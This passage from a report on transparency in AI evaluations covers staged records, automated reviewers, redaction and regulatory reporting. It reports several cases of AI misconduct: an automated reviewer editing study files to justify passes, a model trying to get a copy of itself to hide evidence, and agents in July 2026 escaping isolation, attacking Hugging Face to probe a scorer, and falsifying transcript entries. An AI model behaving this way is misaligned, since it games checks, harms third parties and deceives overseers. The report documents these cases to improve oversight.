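The timeline starts with a long period of setting up tools and permissions, with frequent help from the operator. About three-quarters of the tokens later went to writing and reviewing the manuscript. Of the main agent's 580 outputs, the judge labelled 56 as reflecting, 27 as interpreting evidence, and only two as forming a hypothesis. The researchers who ran the evaluation concluded that the agents produced thorough negative findings rather than new ideas, which fits these figures.

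Pilditch and colleagues looked up the final paper's 46 references in three registries of academic work and could not confirm 18 of them, compared with four of 69 in the human-written paper. A reference missing from the registries is not necessarily fabricated, but a reviewer can start by checking those 18.

The team tested the labels by having Opus 4.7 label each of the 580 outputs five times. All five labels matched for 474 outputs (81.7%). This measures the judge's consistency but not its error rate, which is unknown without human labels for comparison. The judge was also the same model as the agent. It had to choose one main label for each output, so it may have labelled a hypothesis as "interpreting evidence" if the agent formed it while discussing a result. A reviewer could test the finding about hypotheses by reading the 83 outputs labelled as reflecting or interpreting evidence.

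The package warns the reviewer if repeated labels agree, on average, less than 80% or more than 95% of the time. Very high agreement can occur if the judge responds to the category names and ignores their definitions. The evaluator can test for this by replacing the names with neutral codes and running the judge again.

Some results were much less complete than the activity labels. A prototype scanner found 922 cases in which one agent session opened a file that another had written, but the purpose of 558 remained unclear. Opening a file also doesn't show that the agent used its contents. The default setting could also cause errors, because it selects the earliest successful attempt at a task if there is one. A reviewer who wants to understand failures has to choose the attempts herself.

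The recorded facts and the links to the transcript are the most dependable parts of the report. Pilditch and colleagues did not measure whether the package saves reviewers time or helps them find more problems.

### An automated reviewer with and without running the code

The experiment by Bai and colleagues comes closer to measuring what a reviewer gains from the records, though the reviewer in it is an AI system. They built MechEvalAgent, the automated checker mentioned earlier, on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. It receives a study's plan, code, data, a guide to the code and the final report, and answers pass-or-fail questions in three areas:

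- coherence, such as whether the conclusions match the recorded results
- reproducibility, such as whether the code runs and a repeat gives the same results
- generalisability, such as whether the finding holds in another model

The agent that repeats the experiment can't see the original report, so it can't copy the expected answer. A separate agent compares the two sets of results. The whole check runs three times, and an item must pass all three times.

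Of the 30 studies, 20 were by AI agents. Ten of these were replications of known findings, and ten were answers to open-ended questions. Three of the paper's authors served as the human experts and used the same checklist, and each study was reviewed by one expert. The experts found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. Its verdicts agreed with the experts' on 86.4% of the checks for replications, and on 80.5% for both the open-ended questions and the human-written projects.

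Bai and colleagues then repeated the test with two restricted versions:

| Version | What it could read | Could it run code? | What it checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | all files | yes | everything |
| No-Execution | all files | no | code quality, replication, generalisability |
| Doc-Only | the final report | no | the same, plus consistency |

Agreement with the experts fell to about 45% on average for the restricted versions, and both failed too many items. The Doc-Only result suggests that reviewing from the paper alone is unreliable. The No-Execution result is more relevant to staged reporting, because that version had all the files and still did poorly.

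Showing the steps can still be useful. Some of the No-Execution checks covered questions that the original files cannot settle, such as whether repeated runs give stable results or whether a finding holds in a new model. The No-Execution version also skipped the consistency checks, because even the full system does those without running code. On those checks, which compare the plan, code, results and conclusions, the full system agreed with the experts 90–100% of the time in most categories. Reading the files seems to have been enough for these checks, but a reviewer who wants to know whether the result can be reproduced still has to run something.

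The headline agreement of over 80% is limited evidence, because a reviewer who passed everything unread would probably have agreed with the experts at least three-quarters of the time. MechEvalAgent passed about 76% of checks, and the experts found fewer problems than it did. Recovering 67 of 87 known problems is better evidence, since that reviewer would have recovered none.

The 51 extra problems should also be interpreted with caution. Some reflect different readings of the checklist. MechEvalAgent counted repeated blocks of code as redundant where the experts did not, and it and the experts agreed on only 30–40% of those checks. The experts rated the system's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but they were judging their own system and could see its explanations. The paper's appendix gives per-study averages that imply about 137 extra problems instead of 51, and it doesn't reconcile the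 figures. Each study had only one expert, so there is no way to tell how often two experts would have agreed.

In two cases, experts and MechEvalAgent each caught something the other missed. An expert criticised one study for switching to a larger model without justification, but MechEvalAgent found that the code switched only if the original model failed to load. In another study, the report presented a neuron's score of +0.13 as an average over the full task. An expert noticed that the score came from a single translation task, which MechEvalAgent had missed.

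The experts averaged 2.2 hours per study, but their time ranged from 1.0 hour for replications to 3.35 hours for human-written projects. MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for the AI-generated studies and about an hour for the human-written ones.

### Seventy teams and one dataset

Intermediate outputs can also reveal agreement that final verdicts hide. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2020), 70 teams analysed the same brain scans of 108 people making decisions about risk. For each of nine hypotheses, every team answered yes or no to whether a particular brain region showed significant activity.

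No two teams used the same workflow, and their answers often differed. According to the figures in *The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary on the study, 37.1% of teams said yes to the first hypothesis. For the other hypotheses, the share ranged from 5.7% to 84.3%.

Before answering, each team produced a statistical map showing how strong the evidence of activity was at every point in the brain. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues report that verdicts varied substantially even among teams whose maps were highly correlated. Not all 70 teams had similar maps. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, quote the original finding that "a large cluster of teams" had strongly correlated maps.

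Correlation measures whether two maps are high and low in the same places, not whether they are equally strong. Suppose one team's map has a value of 3.4 in the region of interest, another's has 2.8, and the significance cut-off is 3. The teams give opposite answers even if their maps have the same pattern.

Taylor and colleagues illustrate this with nine teams' maps for the first hypothesis. When they hid all values below a cut-off, three maps looked almost empty. When they showed the weaker values in fainter colours, two of the three had clear patterns similar to those of other teams, while the third was weak everywhere. Publishing only the thresholded maps would have made activity just below the cut-off look the same as a real absence of activity.

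They conclude that the disagreement came mainly from applying a cut-off before comparing the results. That explains much of it, but the teams' methods also produced maps of different strength, and anyone who needed a yes or no would have got different answers from different teams. The maps show where the disagreement arose. They also let Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combine the evidence across teams, which produced significant consensus about the active regions.

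AI evaluators face a similar problem when they decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Two evaluators could reach opposite verdicts from almost identical results on individual tasks. If they publish those results, a reviewer can see whether they disagree about how the model performed or only about whether it crossed the threshold.

### Reviewer overload and false assurance

One objection to staged reporting is that reviewers are already short of time. Submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025. Checking the files behind the 2025 submissions would take about 47,000 hours if one expert per submission spent 2.2 hours on the task. More records could also make reviews worse if reviewers skim them all instead of checking some properly.

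This is a good argument against expecting every reviewer to read every record, but a weaker one against providing the records, because a reviewer with half an hour can still trace one claim and check the counts. Bai and colleagues suggest having automated systems do tasks such as running code and comparing outputs, so that people can concentrate on interpretation and importance. Their results give this some support, since most of MechEvalAgent's extra findings concerned reproducibility and generalisability, which take people the longest to check.

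However, automated reviewers need supervision. In early trials, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a study's files to justify a pass, even though it had been told not to. Stricter instructions mostly stopped this, and the team also restricted its access to files and tracked every change. The system also tended to give a pass when a checklist item was ambiguous. A reviewer who relies on such a system should keep its log and read some of its passes as well as its failures.

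False assurance is harder to prevent, because a completed checklist looks thorough even if its items were the wrong ones. One item on MechEvalAgent's checklist passes if a finding holds in a new model for at least one example. In some cases, the system checked only whether the early layers played a similar role in the new model, which the experts considered insufficient. Bai and colleagues also noticed informally that MechEvalAgent could find more problems without the checklist. They acknowledge that a pass does not guarantee quality, much as Lan and colleagues do in their auditing proposal.

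A result such as "passed 21 of 23 checks" is itself an end-point score. To make it useful, the reviewer should publish the evidence for each answer and allow "unclear" as a third option. Timelines can mislead in a similar way. Transect's built-in activity labels form a continuous band, but the judge doesn't assess every turn separately, so some turns take their label from a neighbouring turn. The tables behind the band record which turns were labelled this way.

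No experiment here compares human reviewers who have the staged records with others who have only the final result. Researchers could run one by planting known errors in a set of studies, giving both groups the same amount of time, and counting the errors found and the false alarms raised. Until then, reviewers can limit false assurance by stating what they read. If a reviewer writes "I found no cheating in 30 random transcripts", readers can infer that cheating the reviewer would recognise probably affects less than about 10% of runs. They can't infer any limit from "I reviewed the transcripts and found no cheating".

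## Deciding who may see each stage

Reviewers can read only what evaluators and developers give them, and evaluators and developers sometimes have good reasons to withhold a record. A transcript may contain test answers, instructions for making a weapon, a customer's address or a company's unpublished methods. Some stages contain more of this material than others, so a reason to withhold one record rarely justifies withholding them all.

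### Leaked test material

Contamination, the spread of test material into later models' training data, is a risk at every stage that contains questions or answers, including the task files, transcripts, answer key and judge's written reasons. An agent with a browser can also find this material during a test. Kapoor and colleagues found many agents looking up answers on Hugging Face, but those answers came from the benchmark itself, not from published logs.

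Even when the test is private, evaluators can usually publish the table of item numbers and verdicts, the flow table, the settings and the judge's error rates.

Too much secrecy makes contamination harder to detect. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that an average score cannot show whether a model has improved or was trained on the test items. Suppose a model passes 90% of the items that have appeared online and 50% of equally difficult items that have not. If the test has equal numbers of each, the average is an unremarkable 70%. A reader with the result for each item and a list of the public items would see the gap. The paper proposes shared records of where each item has been used and of any reported contamination.

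An evaluator who publishes her questions can add a canary string, an unusual sequence of characters that marks a file as test material. Developers can then filter the file out of their training data. This works only if they cooperate, and it doesn't stop an agent that is browsing during a test from finding the file.

### Dangerous content

In tests of biological, chemical or hacking skills, the prompts, reasoning and answers may all be hazardous, but the counts and verdicts usually are not. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, lists detailed information on acquiring chemical or biological weapons and little-known facts about particular pathogens as examples of hazardous material. The case for withholding this material relies mostly on expert judgement, because it would be unsafe to publish it to test the effects.

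Readers can still assess some aspects of a redacted example. In the sample question from McCaslin and colleagues, black marks replace the pathogen and the genetic change, but the instructions remain. The sample answer gives the number of steps removed and their approximate length, and a note gives the question's difficulty as the 54th percentile. Readers can tell what kind of task it was and how much detail the model gave, but not whether the answer was correct.

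Interpretability researchers face the same problem with their prompts. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) studies classifiers that read a model's activations to detect risky requests, and some of the requests it used were themselves sensitive. The paper therefore omits the request text and releases the classifier scores under meaningless identifiers. Readers can recompute statistics from the scores but cannot judge whether the researchers labelled the requests sensibly.

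The paper also warns that exact scores can identify individual requests. Someone who already has the private data could find the request that scored 0.4173925, because probably no other request has that score. Rounding the score to 0.42 would make this harder, but it would also prevent readers from reproducing results that depend on small differences.

### Personal data and passwords

Intermediate outputs can expose more private information than the final answer. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, lists database queries, tool inputs, reasoning and messages between agents as places where this happens. An agent might read a customer's whole file to reply "your refund is on its way". The problem is small in tests such as τ-Bench, where the customers are simulated, and much larger in logs from real use.

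*Soei* (2026), which proposes a system for recording the work of coding agents, reports an automated search of five months of one developer's logs. The search found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 16 of 45 sessions. They appeared in 1,326 records, of which only 44 were prompts from the human and the rest were the agents' own messages and tool inputs. The 208 high-confidence matches came from five different keys, so the agents had repeated each key about 40 times on average. Deleting the prompt in which the developer first typed a key would have left most of the copies in place.

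Even if the developer had released only five of the 45 sessions, chosen at random, there would have been a 90% chance that at least one contained such a string. *Soei*'s system filters out secrets before saving anything, and the search found none in the filtered record. Personal details, such as a customer's account of an illness, are harder to filter because they lack the recognisable formats of access keys. An evaluator can replace each name with a consistent label such as "Customer 1", so that a reviewer can still follow who did what, and then have a person check a sample for details that the replacement missed.

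### Trade secrets and copied models

A developer may want to protect its system prompts, scaffolds, training methods and its model's internal workings. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, cite research in which outsiders worked out details of a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigned to possible next words. They add that an evaluator who works with several companies could unintentionally carry know-how between them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern about evaluators working in a developer's offices, who might learn how engineers improve an agent's performance. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely, and argue that safeguards from other industries would probably contain the risk.

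Another risk of releasing raw reasoning is that a competitor could train its own model to imitate it, which developers call distillation. DeepSeek did this openly with its own R1 model, using R1's outputs to train smaller models. Reasoning is especially useful for distillation because it shows the steps as well as the answer. The risk depends heavily on quantity, so a developer has much less reason to withhold a dozen excerpts than a million transcripts. The developer could also publish summaries of the reasoning, but reviewers would not know what the summaries left out.

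Companies also withhold information because it is embarrassing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* acknowledges that developers may fear the legal and reputational consequences of what evaluators find. Readers cannot tell from a redaction alone whether it covers a trade secret or an embarrassment, so each redaction should come with a reason and, where possible, the name of an outsider who has read the missing passage.

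### Ways of releasing a record

Evaluators have several options between publishing everything and publishing a score.

| Method | What a reviewer can verify | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | every step from the transcripts to the headline number | whether the evaluator recorded every run |
| Redaction | the counts and the visible passages | whether the missing passages support the claim |
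| Random samples | roughly how common a frequent problem is | rare problems, and whether the draw was really random |
| Delayed release | everything, once the records are out | everything, while people are first using the score |
| Encrypted files | everything, with the key | everything, without the key |
| Published hash | that nobody has changed the record since | whether the record was accurate or complete |
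| Gated access | whatever the terms allow her to read | for the public, whether she was right |

Delaying the release of a test's questions works well when the evaluator plans to retire the test, because the questions won't need protection after that. However, errors in the questions also stay hidden until their release. If the τ-Bench Airline tasks had been secret, for instance, companies could have kept choosing agents using a benchmark in which half the tasks were faulty.

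The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Kapoor and colleagues run, stores its logs on Hugging Face in 380 encrypted archives, and its website has a decryption script with a fixed passphrase. Encryption should keep the plain text out of automatically collected training data, but any person or agent that finds the script can read the logs.

*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) shows that outsiders can use such files for analysis that a table of verdicts would not allow. The researchers decrypted 138 archives from three benchmarks, along with some others. In the customer-service runs, the recorded list of actions mixed the agent's actions with the grader's. The researchers separated them by matching the list against the tool calls in the agent's output, then replayed only the agent's actions. This reproduced the recorded result for 97% of the runs with two of the scaffolds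 and 84% with a third. They could then also grade runs that had never received a grade.

A hash works like the checksum in Every Eval Ever's summary files. Anyone with the file can recalculate it to see whether the file has changed. Without a hash, readers have to trust everyone who has handled the results. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), which proposes a common format for agent evaluations, acknowledges that anyone who handles the reports its software currently produces could edit them. Its developers plan to add hashes and digital signatures.

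Hashes are more useful when combined with gated access. Suppose the evaluator with 500 planned runs publishes a hash of each transcript beside its line in the ledger. A reviewer then picks 30 run numbers, reads those transcripts privately and recalculates their hashes. The public sees no test material. If the hashes match, the evaluator did not alter or replace the transcripts after learning which ones the reviewer wanted. This check would not reveal that the evaluator had secretly done 1,000 runs and listed the best 500, which is one reason to fix the number of runs in a dated plan.

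If a hashed record is short, such as "pass" or "fail", anyone can hash each possible result and see which one matches. The evaluator can prevent this by adding a long random string to each record before hashing it, and giving the string only to reviewers.

Gated access comes in degrees. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels:

- At the lowest, evaluators send prompts and read outputs, with minimal information about the model.
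- At the middle level, they also get substantial information and a limited view of the internals, such as some activations.
- At the highest, they get comprehensive information and full access to the internals, and can retrain the model.

Evaluators with the lowest level of access can produce and read transcripts but cannot repeat a circuit analysis. They also need time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

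Developers can protect secrets by giving evaluators temporary accounts, logging every file they open, and providing supervised reading rooms. Other tools would let an evaluator run an analysis without seeing the underlying data, but Charnock and colleagues think these need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for large models.

### What the EU Code requires

Developers who follow the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* have to show a regulator some of their raw records. The code is a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only the most advanced models, those the Act treats as posing a systemic risk. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter,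 and Meta is not on the list.

Under the chapter, a developer prepares a Model Report for the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, and explain the tasks, the scoring and how the developer tried to bring out the model's full abilities. It must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples can be short answers or whole agent runs. The developer must also include any run that matters to understanding a risk.

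With a minimum of five samples per evaluation, a developer with 20 relevant evaluations would send at least 100 samples. Five samples can easily miss fairly common behaviour, but the AI Office can request a sufficiently large number of further samples, which may matter more than the minimum. Because the developer supplies the samples, the AI Office has to trust that they are random unless it can choose the runs itself from a list the developer has already hashed.

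The AI Office and the public receive very different documents:

| | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Document | full Model Report | summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Random samples | at least five per relevant evaluation, and more on request | none required |
| Redactions | only those that national security law requires | to protect safety measures, security and sensitive commercial information |

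The AI Office normally gets the report by the time the model goes on the market. It can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the developer is acting in good faith and sends an interim report. Developers must also keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, and provide it on request. The AI Act's confidentiality rules cover what developers send, so a trade secret is not a reason to withhold a sample from the AI Office.

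According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

### What STREAM asks for

STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, concerns what developers tell the public. Its 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks cover matters such as the number of test items, the exact model version, how graders reached their scores and how many runs the evaluator carried out. A report gets one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for partly satisfying it, and none otherwise. Only information in the report itself counts, not details in other papers.

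For each evaluation, the developer has to publish at least one question with a sample answer. To get full credit, it must also state whether the question is typical of the test in difficulty and relevance. One example can show what the test is like, but not how often the model succeeds or cheats. The EU's five random samples are better for judging that, but the public may never see them.

Developers can leave sensitive details out of a report without losing points if they give those details to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and that party provides a statement for the report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details with such institutes. The statement is most useful if it specifies what the independent party read and checked. For example, "we read 40 questions and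 agreed with the scoring of 38" would tell readers much more than "we received the test questions".

STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting. A badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it completely, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to decide whether a model is safe.

### Logs, scores and raw reasoning in practice

Some leaderboards release logs, while the owners of private tests often publish only scores. METR falls in between, publishing run results but keeping most of its tasks private. Kirgis and colleagues want releasing logs to become the default for new models and major leaderboards, with gated access where necessary.

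For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the model's raw reasoning under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI also provided a version without guardrails and told METR about incidents inside the company. In some of these, the model had tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR could not have learned of the internal incidents from its benchmark runs alone.

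METR could publish any conclusion that depended only on public information, but OpenAI could have blocked the others. METR therefore asks readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI then let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research study the records at its offices. The three published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

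METR concludes from the records that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, although the outcome alone would suggest that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's answers. Days before the attack, the agents had already worked out how to produce the expected answers. But they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained an answer, and many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

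This finding matters for prevention. Hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the motive, whereas removing the impossible tasks might have.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. A model's written reasoning can be misleading, but the conclusion does not depend on it alone, because the agents also discussed the scorer among themselves and divided up the work of investigating it.

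The choice of transcripts also limited what the investigators could conclude. On their first two visits, they had about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They could use these to study how the agents behaved during the attack, but not to estimate what share of agents took part, because the set left out those that did not. After the investigators pointed out that their data were incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the main message board.

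To check whether anything was still missing, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They estimate that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, though some transcripts had gaps. Other reviewers can use the same check whenever two records cover the same events, such as an agent's transcript and the log of a server it used.

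A complete record can still contain false entries. METR found that agents had deliberately falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it cannot rule out subtler ones. Hashing the saved transcripts would not have exposed the false entries, because they were there from the start.

The investigators spent six days on site, and many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. This model was one of the two known to have taken part in the attack. It once overlooked a large amount of data, and another time it invented differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but they expect that some errors remain.

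### What private review gives the public

Critics could reply that gated access only shifts the public's trust from a developer to an evaluator. The Hugging Face investigation gives this objection some support. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed only 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. Readers cannot check whether the published passages are typical.

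OpenAI could also remove any other non-public information. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the work. It admits that its wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions.

Still, readers know much more than they would from OpenAI's account alone. METR disclosed who chose the transcripts, how many it received, what it could not investigate and what OpenAI could remove. It also marked the paraphrased passages and stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers can use these details to decide how far to trust the finding about motive.

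The terms also limited the scope of METR's investigation, which did not cover how OpenAI had trained the models or whether its planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to ask whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour. It estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

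As a regulator, the EU's AI Office can ask a signatory for more samples without being invited, but its confidentiality duties limit what it can tell the public. An outside evaluator such as METR may be able to publish more, but only if the developer gives it access.
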